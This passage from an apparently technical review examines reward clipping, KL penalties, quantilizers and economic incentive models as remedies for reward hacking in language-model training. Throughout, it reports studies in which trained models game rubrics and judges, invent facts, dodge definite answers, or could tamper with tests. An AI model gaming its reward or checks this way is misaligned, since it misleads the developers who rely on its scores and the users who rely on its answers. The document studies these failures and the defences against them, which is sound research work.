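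The last row covers proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO collects a batch of responses and updates the policy several times on that batch. Once a good response is 1 + ε times as likely as it was when the batch was collected, making it more likely brings no further gain. This limit resets with each batch, because the next one starts from the updated policy. With ε = 0.2, a response could become about six times as likely over ten batches and 38 times as likely over twenty. The clipping therefore slows changes to the policy without capping the value of a good score. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) attributes unstable training and some reward hacking to this kind of clipping, and replaces it with a smooth penalty.

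### Clipped scores in Atari games

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari games using the same settings for each. Scores vary widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger learning updates, so a step size that suits one game can be too big or too small for another. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

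van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, measured how much this helped. Without clipping, the typical size of the gradient varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With clipping, it varied by a factor of almost 10,000. Their own method, Pop-Art, rescales the values that the program learns to predict and leaves the rewards unclipped. It reduced the variation to a factor of less than 100.

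Clipping also changed the agents' objective. Most Atari rewards are either zero or larger than 1, so a clipped agent maximizes the number of times it scores rather than its total score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent received the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. The Pop-Art agent missed this strategy because, like the clipped agent, it looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

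Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games at once. The agent's median score was just under 60% of a human's with clipping alone and near zero with neither method. Adding Pop-Art raised the median to 110% with clipping and 101% without it, so clipping mattered much less once the developers had another way to keep learning stable.

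The multitask argument cannot explain this use of clipping, because the game's score was exactly what the designers wanted to maximize and there was no unmeasured task to protect. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clipping as one of several ways to give an agent a different objective that is easier to learn.

### Capping a reward model's score

Developers of language models also hope that clipping will prevent reward hacking. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a reward model that favoured long answers. The model agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 39.3% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, against this model under many combinations of settings, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the original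 chatbot.

A well-chosen limit on the reward led to better answers at about the original length. But a limit of 1 hindered learning, because good answers that scored above it received no extra reward. Once rewards were clipped, the strength of the KL penalty made little difference, which suggests that the effects of clipping and the penalty overlap.

Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores, one for the effect of length and one for everything else, and then discarded the first. Chatbots trained on the remaining score did better than those trained with clipping and length penalties, even though those methods had been tuned more.

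*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of reshaping the reward model's score while training Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO. Lowering a fixed cap on the score reduced reward hacking, and so did strengthening the KL penalty. The method the researchers preferred subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from the new answer's score, then applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

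DeepSeek-V3, another language model, then compared each trained model with the starting model. These win rates adjust for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score relative to reference answers | 70.8% |

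The clipped score probably failed because its limits moved. As the policy finds higher-scoring answers, the running mean rises and so does the ceiling, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by exploiting the same error. The sigmoid worked for two passes through the data. Rescaling worked for the first, but win rates fell during the second.

A sigmoid never becomes flat, but it greatly reduces the advantage of extreme scores. Suppose two answers score 4 and 6 points above the reference answer. With the penalty weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the original score would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by exp(400) in the best policy, compared with about 22 for the sigmoid. This reduction is useful because the reward model's estimated probabilities stopped tracking the judge's win rates above about 0.8.

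Chen and colleagues' two-score method also ended at 0.0% in this comparison, with answers about four times as long as the starting model's. The two papers used different models and data. Chen and colleagues also compared the best results from many settings, while Fu and colleagues tested the policy at the end of one pass. Removing a length bias may therefore help a carefully tuned run without making it safe to keep training.

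Much of the benefit from bounded rewards may again come from stable learning. PPO trains a second network called a critic to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions erratic. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic. In one GRPO experiment, the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 68% to 52% with the original score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the original score, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues also concede that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version of a model from each run. It mainly kept performance high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

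Other recent papers limit rewards for a similar mix of purposes. *ConfClip* (2025) limits rewards to prevent large updates towards wrong answers. *LongR* (2026) sets a minimum reward of −1 but no new maximum, which raised a score for reasoning about long documents from 36.2% to 37.0%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cap on the reward for each step of a solution, meant to stop models from earning more by repeating themselves. If the cap is zero, for example, an extra step can't increase the total reward.

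### Why a cap stops extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause under a KL penalty. In the earlier example, one policy produced errors above a million in 0.001% of its responses, which raised the average by about 15. With rewards capped at 10, those responses add at most 0.0001 to the average.

If all rewards lie between 0 and c, any policy can raise the average reward by at most c·√(KL/2). With c = 10 and the KL divergence of 0.0003 from the earlier example, the limit is about 0.12. A best policy under a KL penalty also exists again, because exp(r/β) is at most exp(c/β).

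However, the developer has to cap the reward for each response rather than the average reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who caps the average by applying a sigmoid to it. A policy can still bring the average close to the ceiling with a few extreme responses. There is then little more reward to gain, so the penalty keeps the rest of the policy's behaviour almost unchanged, and true value stays near its starting level.

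### From a cap to a quantilizer

Suppose the developer replaces r(y) with the smaller of r(y) and c, and then lets β approach zero. In the formula for the best policy, every response at or above the cap has its probability multiplied by the same factor, exp(c/β), before rescaling. These responses therefore keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. A response below the cap has a smaller factor, and its probability relative to the others shrinks by exp(−(c − r(y))/β), which approaches zero. The limit is

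π(y) = π₀(y)/q if r(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where q is the share of the reference policy's responses that reach the cap. This is a quantilizer, with the same limit on hidden harm. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/q), so the distance stays finite even as the penalty vanishes.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this result for rewards that take only two values, such as those for right and wrong answers.

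In the three-response example, a cap of 1 gives the good and hacked responses the same reward. The table shows the true value of the best policy at each incentive strength:

| 1/β | No cap | Cap at 1 | Cap at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 10 | −1.99 | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| 50 | −2.00 | 0.925 | −1.38 |

With the cap at 1, the policy approaches the 0.4-quantilizer, which has a true value of 0.925, as the incentive gets stronger. True value never falls along the way, because there are only two levels of reward and the responses at the higher level are better on average. The developer now has to find the right cap instead of the right β. With the cap at 1.1, the hacked response still has a small advantage in reward, so a strong enough incentive brings the hacking back.

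A very small β isn't necessary either. With rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman shows that a share μ of responses will reach the higher reward if

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − q)/q)

For a target of 90%, β is 0.38 in the three-response example, where q = 0.4, and 0.11 if only one reference response in a thousand passes.

When a developer applies a fixed cap to many prompts, the share of responses that reach it varies from prompt to prompt, whereas a quantilizer uses the same q for every prompt. If only one reference response in a million reaches the cap on a hard prompt, hidden harm could rise a millionfold. If no response reaches it, the cap has no effect. Fu and colleagues score each answer relative to a reference answer, which should reduce this problem. Their method produced higher win rates than applying the same kind of function to the original score.

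The cap also limits improvement when the proxy is good. Suppose, in the earlier case, that errors are independent, normally distributed and vary as much as true value, and that a tenth of reference responses reach the cap. True value then levels off about 1.2 standard deviations above its starting average, while without the cap it would keep rising indefinitely.

### When training does not reach the limit

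The limit requires a penalty that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. With no penalty, a policy that always gives the same passing response gets the same reward as one that keeps the reference policy's variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training without a penalty concentrates on the successful strategies that were most common at the start, which may include a hack.

Dymetman argues that even a small penalty may fail in practice, because a language model can learn to repeat one passing answer more easily than to reproduce the right mixture of all of them. In a toy experiment, a model wrote sequences of three symbols, and a sequence passed if its first and last symbols matched. The model received only the previous symbol as input, so it could not represent the quantilizer's distribution. It put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences at 1/β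 = 5, and on just one at 1/β = 10. A model given both earlier symbols also collapsed when the penalty was weak enough.

This affects safety as well as variety, because the quantilizer's limit on hidden harm no longer holds if training settles on a single harmful response that originally had a one-in-a-million probability.

The developer could instead train the model to imitate the reference policy's passing responses. This preserves more variety, but in the toy experiment the model that best met this objective passed only 39% of the time, up from 35% before training. The model trained with a very weak penalty passed almost every time.

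### Caps on pay

A salesperson with a capped commission earns the full rate up to a target and nothing extra beyond it, whereas a lower rate weakens the incentive for every sale. However, a cap and a lower rate can have the same effect. In the pay model's worked example, a piece rate of 1 with a cap at 1.33 units of measured output leads the agent to supply 1.33 units of measured effort and 0.33 units of unmeasured effort. An uncapped piece rate of 0.5 leads to the same amounts of effort.

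A cap and a lower rate have different effects when circumstances vary. If some salespeople can easily exceed the target, a cap gives them no reason to do so, while a lower rate still rewards each extra sale. In the three-response example, the cap works better because it removes only the harmful incentive to replace good responses with hacked ones. A lower rate weakens both that incentive and the useful incentive to replace plain responses with good ones.

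The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole make a multitask case for caps on bonuses in *Bonus Culture* (2016). In their model, firms compete for talented workers by offering larger bonuses, which draw effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. If one firm cut its bonuses, it could lose its best workers, so a legal cap on bonuses at all firms can help, though it may cause other distortions. Competition for workers has no counterpart in training, since a model cannot leave for a developer who offers a higher reward.

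The case against caps starts from Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 argument for linear pay. In their model, luck does not change the agent's attitude to risk or the cost of further work. Each day therefore presents the same problem, and the best contract offers the same incentive every day, so total pay rises in a straight line with total output. A cap removes the incentive once pay reaches it, which gives workers a reason to hold results back for the next period.

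Executives seem to respond to caps in this way. In a 1985 study of company accounts, Paul Healy found that managers who had reached their maximum bonus tended to make accounting choices that moved profits into later years. Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan confirmed this in 1995, but they did not find, as Healy had, that managers also deferred profits when these were too low for any bonus.

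This objection mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot that receives one score per answer. The chatbot cannot save part of a good answer for the next prompt, and reaching the cap on one prompt doesn't reduce the reward available on another. The objection still applies when a model performs a long task and the developer caps its total reward. A coding agent whose reward stops rising after eight of ten tests pass has no reason to fix the other two. Capping each reward separately, as in the Atari games, avoids that problem but makes many small successes worth more than one large one.

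The multitask reason for a cap applies best to reward learning when a developer rewards several qualities and one of them only needs to reach a certain level. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) examines a reward model that scores harmlessness from −36 to 0, and finds that people generally consider answers above about −12 acceptable. A developer who stops rewarding harmlessness beyond that point leaves more room to improve helpfulness, as long as helpfulness has its own reward. If there is only one score, a cap removes the incentive to sacrifice unscored qualities for scores above the cap, but it doesn't add an incentive to improve them.

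## Does training divert effort or exploit errors?

The multitask argument for weak incentives assumes that the agent must divide a limited resource, such as working time, among tasks. A builder who spends an hour on speed has an hour less for care. But true value can also fall behind a proxy even when no resource is scarce, and in some of those cases weaker incentives help little.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by mechanism. In regressional Goodhart, a high score reflects luck as well as quality, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to cases so unusual that the measure stops working, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it. The causal and adversarial categories include manipulation, where someone changes the measure directly, like a teacher who alters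 grades. The paper has no separate category for diversion, where the measure stays accurate about everything it covers and the loss falls on something it leaves out.

A medical chatbot trained on a checklist of useful facts could fail in all of these ways. It might include more facts but explain them less clearly, which is diversion. A mediocre answer might score well because the automatic judge happened to score it too high, which is noise. The chatbot might write much longer answers than any the developer used to test the judge, and the judge might score these unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Or the chatbot might state that it has covered every item, and the judge might accept the claim, which is manipulation.

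### A proxy that omits attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models diversion in a general mathematical form. A person values L attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only J of them. The person's true utility U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the system reaches C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

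Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose these both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
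|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Limited optimization works well here because each further unit of revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. If the system started with all four attributes at 5, any optimization of the proxy would do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large when moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the table is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them.

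They also examine remedies other than stopping. A designer can reward the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource, and change the objective as these attributes improve. At the start of the example, a unit of resource adds seven times as much utility when spent on revenue as on diversity, but the two are equal once both attributes reach 5. Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes. That would achieve nothing here, because the omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, already use 98 of the 100 units.

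Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The designer could reward revenue and diversity together while holding the other two attributes fixed, then do the same for engagement and well-being. But this requires measuring well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard.

The system has to trade one attribute against another only once it reaches the limit. Before that, it can raise revenue without lowering anything else, much as the teachers in Andhra Pradesh could add classes outside school hours.

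### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to language models. An answer has N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. The model divides a fixed effort budget B among them, and each quality rises with the effort spent on it, at a diminishing rate. If the designer values quality i at w_i and the evaluation rewards it at r_i, the model acts as if its value were

λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w_i otherwise

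where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's own values. Dividing this by w_i gives the distortion index. Every unevaluated quality has the lowest index, 1 − λ, and Wang and Huang prove that the model puts less effort than is ideal into these qualities.

They suggest that developers compute the index before releasing a model. A developer could estimate r_i from how the reward model's score changes with each quality, and w_i by asking experts. If the reward model rewards pleasantness too much relative to accuracy, for example, the index predicts flattery.

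The proof shows that incomplete evaluation distorts effort, but not how strong incentives should be. Wang and Huang treat λ as a property of the model to be estimated, not something the designer chooses. If we read λ as incentive strength, its best value is always zero, because at zero the model shares the designer's values exactly. Rewards in their setup can move effort between qualities but cannot increase the total, so incomplete rewards can only do harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent, by contrast, may work harder when paid more, so some incentive can be worthwhile despite the distortion.

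Wang and Huang briefly discuss correlated qualities, which they say reduce underinvestment without eliminating it. For example, better reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, so coherence could benefit even if the evaluation ignores it. But a quality can receive less effort than is ideal and still be better than it was before training. Their model obscures this because effort is already divided ideally at λ = 0, so no quality can improve unless another gets worse. A real model is unlikely to be so efficient before reward training, so several qualities can probably improve together.

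They also argue that distortion grows without limit as models gain tools. Each pair of tools can create a new quality to check, such as whether the model correctly passes a search result to a calculator. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities evaluated approaches zero.

That follows from their assumptions, but the claim about distortion also requires it to increase as the evaluated share falls, which they do not prove. Suppose all qualities are equally valuable, each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. The table shows how much of the ideal value is lost under two assumptions about rewards:

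| Share of qualities evaluated | Loss if each evaluated quality earns a fixed reward | Loss if total reward grows with the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

If rewards are fixed, a few evaluated qualities among thousands can divert only a little effort, so the loss shrinks. The loss grows when the developer concentrates an ever larger total reward on those few qualities. More tools may well make reward hacking worse, but the proposition doesn't prove that they do.

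### What a language model might run short of

Wang and Huang justify the budget by noting that any answer uses a finite amount of computation. But training can change that amount. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, and an AI judge scored each answer against a checklist, or rubric. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so the model could add facts without removing anything.

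*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines length more directly. After training on medical rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four times as much and covered more of the criteria. However, its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether a response is appropriate for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the answers by 42% did not improve this score. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. If the reader's attention were scarcer than the model's space, shorter answers should have helped at least a little.

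A model also has a fixed number of parameters, so learning one skill could weaken another. If limited capacity were the main problem, larger models should be less affected. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which exploited the judge's errors about as much as the smaller model did. This result is consistent with the problem being in the measure, but it doesn't show whether larger models neglect unmeasured qualities less.

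The clearest fixed budget is the target that developers set for KL divergence from the reference policy. Better answers and hacking can compete for this permitted divergence. A constraint meant to protect unmeasured qualities can thus create some of the competition that the economic argument assumes.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Noise alone is a poor reason for weak incentives in training. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure. But when true value and independent errors follow bell curves, true value keeps rising as optimization gets stronger, so weakening the incentive gives up real gains. This may not hold when errors are heavy-tailed, but capping the reward is a better remedy for that than raising the KL penalty. A developer can also reduce random errors by averaging several ratings of the same answer.

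*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training and finds that reward errors can help by keeping a policy from stalling at mediocre responses. For example, if the reward model wrongly gives a mediocre response the same score as a bad one, the policy is less likely to settle on the mediocre response. Whether an error helps or harms depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

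Weaker incentives are easier to justify when the measure fails on unfamiliar answers, which is the usual reason engineers give for a KL penalty. A developer can also update the measure. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model supplied new judgements during training. When the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each update realigned it, but overoptimization returned within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

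A small distance from the reference policy does not always mean that this risk is low. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions that earned more reward by avoiding definite answers. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.0073. At first sight, staying close to the reference policy did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

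But if those figures covered whole answers, accuracy at the two steps could differ by at most about 8 percentage points. The log probably records an average per token, so the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger. The size of the fall is also uncertain because the test was small, though accuracy declined on all 16 tasks over the full run. A developer who sets a limit on KL divergence needs to know whether the training software reports it per token or per whole answer.

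### Manipulation as a reason for weak pay

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that manipulation can take the place of noise as the reason for weak pay. Suppose the measure is x = t + m, where t is real work and m is faked output. Faking costs the agent m²/(2k), so a larger k makes it easier. At piece rate α, the agent fakes until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it, which gives m = kα. The cost of the faking is then

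kα²/2

The risk premium in the original model was rσ²α²/2. With k in place of rσ², the two are identical, and for a single task the best rate is

α = 1 / (1 + kc″)

where c″ is how fast the marginal cost of real work rises. If k and c″ are both 1, the best rate is a half, and half of the measured output is fake. The principal tolerates this because a lower rate would also reduce real work. The faked output itself is not the problem, since the principal can allow for it by paying a lower salary. The loss is the effort that the agent wastes on faking, which total pay has to cover.

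This reason does not carry over directly to training, because a designer doesn't have to compensate a language model for wasted effort. In training, manipulation does harm when it replaces useful behaviour. The teacher in Greenville could leak test answers and still teach the class, but a chatbot gives only one answer to each prompt, so a hacked answer replaces a real one. In that case, weaker incentives help by preventing rare hacks from becoming common. A coding agent on a long task is more like the teacher, because it could solve the problem and also tamper with the tests.

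An alternative is to make manipulation less profitable by checking for it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against a proxy reward model but randomly audited some answers. An audited answer received a more reliable "gold" score instead of the proxy score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set amount. With the audit probability multiplied by the fine held constant, Wang and colleagues compared how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's:

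| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the erratic training signal that rare, large fines produce. Variation in rewards can make learning harder even though a language model is not risk-averse. Frequent audits also give the model more gold scores to learn from. But when Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without fines, the win rate was only 68.0%, so the extra scores probably explain little of the gain.

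### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Researchers can test whether training diverts effort by tracking qualities that the reward omits. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied instructions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. They rewarded models only for meeting these constraints, and used another AI model to rate how well the answers dealt with the actual request. The average constraint score across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

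This looks like diversion, because the program checked the constraints correctly but ignored the answer. However, this doesn't show that the models lacked the resources to both meet the constraints and answer. Sometimes the easiest way to meet a constraint is to leave out the answer. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than five digits, though it had given a good explanation without the constraint.

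Yoon and colleagues then also rewarded the neglected quality. They first tried a bonus for answers that were likely under the original model given the request without the constraint, but the trained models earned it by repeating predictable phrases. A fixed bonus for answers within a moderate range of likelihood, with no reward at all above that range, worked better. Answer quality stayed at 4.6 and the constraint score reached 34.6. That score is lower than the original 44.9, which may reflect real competition between the tasks, but some of the 44.9 came from answers that ignored the request.

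Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's errors from omissions in the rubric. They trained models with a weak or a strong AI judge and used three stronger judges to check the results. In medicine, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A stronger judge also reduced the decline in overall quality, which other AI models rated from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Judging errors therefore seem to account for more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science, although Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

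The rest of the decline may come from what the rubric rewards. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. In medicine, training with the strong judge had these effects:

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
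| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |

The number of claims in each answer rose as factual correctness fell, so the fall may not be comparable to workers in Fujian taking less care over each item. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but the *share* of claims that were false hardly changed. The raters marked answers down for the number of errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if each claim was as reliable as before. Completeness and conciseness compete more directly, because every added fact takes more words.

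Wang and colleagues found that training had a larger effect on behaviours the proxy over-rewarded than on those that didn't affect its score. Neither of their proxies distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. One gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty, and models trained on it made up facts about nonexistent things such as studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained on it made up facts in only 17% to 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

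Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not the model adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user. If training took effort away from everything the reward ignored, the models should have become easier to mislead. But their tendency to follow wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level. Training may have taken some effort away from answering ordinary factual questions, since accuracy on them fell by 5 or 6 percentage points even with the first proxy.

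Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling, so much of this extra reward came without the answers getting worse overall.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a related side effect of training on answers that a program can check, which is that models often become much less willing to decline a question. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero reward, a model loses nothing by guessing. We can explain this without a shortage of effort, and penalizing wrong answers would address it more directly than weakening incentives.

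### When other qualities improve

A quality can also decline because the reward gives it too little weight, even though the rubric includes it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted a chat rubric into five qualities. As the total score rose, scores for communication style stagnated and scores for conciseness fell. Xia and colleagues then compared answers on each quality separately and gave the qualities equal weight. The total rubric score rose about as fast as before, but the average late-training score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, increased from 67.4 to 72.5. The model could therefore improve in neglected areas without losing much rubric score. This doesn't rule out competition between qualities, because even a real trade-off lowers the total score only slightly when that score is near its maximum.

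Training sometimes improves qualities it does not reward. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a rubric-based method that favours precision over coverage. Its reward did not include safety, but the trained model's answers were safer and more complete than the original model's, and about as accurate and relevant. Compared with training for coverage, the method raised safety by 1.67 points on a 7-point scale and conciseness by 2.64.

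The effect can also vary by subject, even when the kind of reward is the same. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges that couldn't see the rubric compared answers from rubric-trained models with answers from the original model. In medicine, one judge preferred the original model's answers in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In creative and other writing, both preferred them in at most about 1% of pairs. The judges disagreed in science, where one preferred the original model's answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

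*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also investigates why the medical rubric did so much harm. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A correct decision about urgent care could earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. This resembles an agent choosing easy tasks over hard ones, except that the rubric already included the important task. The problem was that a model could make up for missing that task by collecting easier points.

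A stronger KL penalty restored the appropriateness of the medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Changing how the rubric combined its criteria worked better. Under the new scoring, an answer earned points for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them, and certain failures listed in the rubric cancelled those points. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0, but appropriateness was still well below the original model's 54.1.

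## Does practice strengthen the reward as measurement improves?

Under the multitask model, developers should use strong incentives where they can measure everything that matters and weaker ones where they can't. One place to check whether they do is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks the language model's answers. The verifier might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the language model's code against a set of tests. By the multitask model's reasoning, the KL penalty should be smaller, and so the incentive stronger, for RLVR than for chat.

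The engineers' rationale also suggests strengthening the reward as measurement improves, because a penalty against unfamiliar answers is unnecessary when the score is accurate everywhere. The two accounts differ only when the model has other tasks. A perfect check on mathematics would remove the engineers' main reason for a penalty, but an economist would still ask how the training affects the model's conversation or its knowledge of history.

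### Recipes that drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, gives a reward of 1 for a final answer equivalent to the known one and −1 for any other. It omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. This argument is about the movement the penalty would restrict, not the quality of the measure. Separately, *DAPO* justifies its fixed reward rule on measurement grounds, because learned reward models usually suffer from reward hacking.

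Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rule-based verifier removes the usual reason for the penalty, which is concern about unfamiliar answers. They add that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use, and may improve results.

Later recipes also left out the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, and *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, follow DAPO in doing so. *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO as its baseline, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. Most of these recipes took the setting from DAPO, so they are not independent evidence against the penalty.

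### Recipes that keep it

The training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an early and influential reasoning model, included a KL penalty. Its successor *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) comes closest to what the economists would recommend. Its developers trained one model on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests together, using fixed rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks and another model to score general answers against a rubric for each prompt. They found that different domains need penalties of different strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. They report this as a practical observation and do not derive it from the quality of the measures.

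Other developers keep the penalty for reasons that have little to do with errors in the score. *APO* (2025) trained a model to reason about images. Without a penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse, which the paper attributes to forgetting. With a penalty, it did consistently better on general tests. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) used a penalty to guard against repetitive text, applying it to tokens the model was already fairly sure of. A weight of 0.001 raised the score on a programming test from 26.6 to 29.4, while a weight of 0.005 lowered it to 26.2.

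Theorem proving is the most awkward case for a simple link between measurement and incentives, because a proof checker is about as reliable as a measure can be. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) nevertheless raises the KL coefficient to 0.1 to keep the model's proofs varied. Variety is valuable because a prover can make many attempts at a theorem and needs only one to succeed, but the checker scores each proof separately. The heavier penalty by itself stopped the success rate over many attempts from deteriorating, but it did not substantially improve on the original model. The multitask argument explains this choice better than the engineers' rationale does, because the score is accurate and variety is again the unmeasured task.

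At the other extreme, some rewards do not check correctness at all. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards answers to which a second model assigns high probability, and keeps a KL penalty to limit drift towards that model. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewards a model for its own certainty. Training eventually collapsed, often into very short answers, and in most cases a penalty only delayed the collapse.

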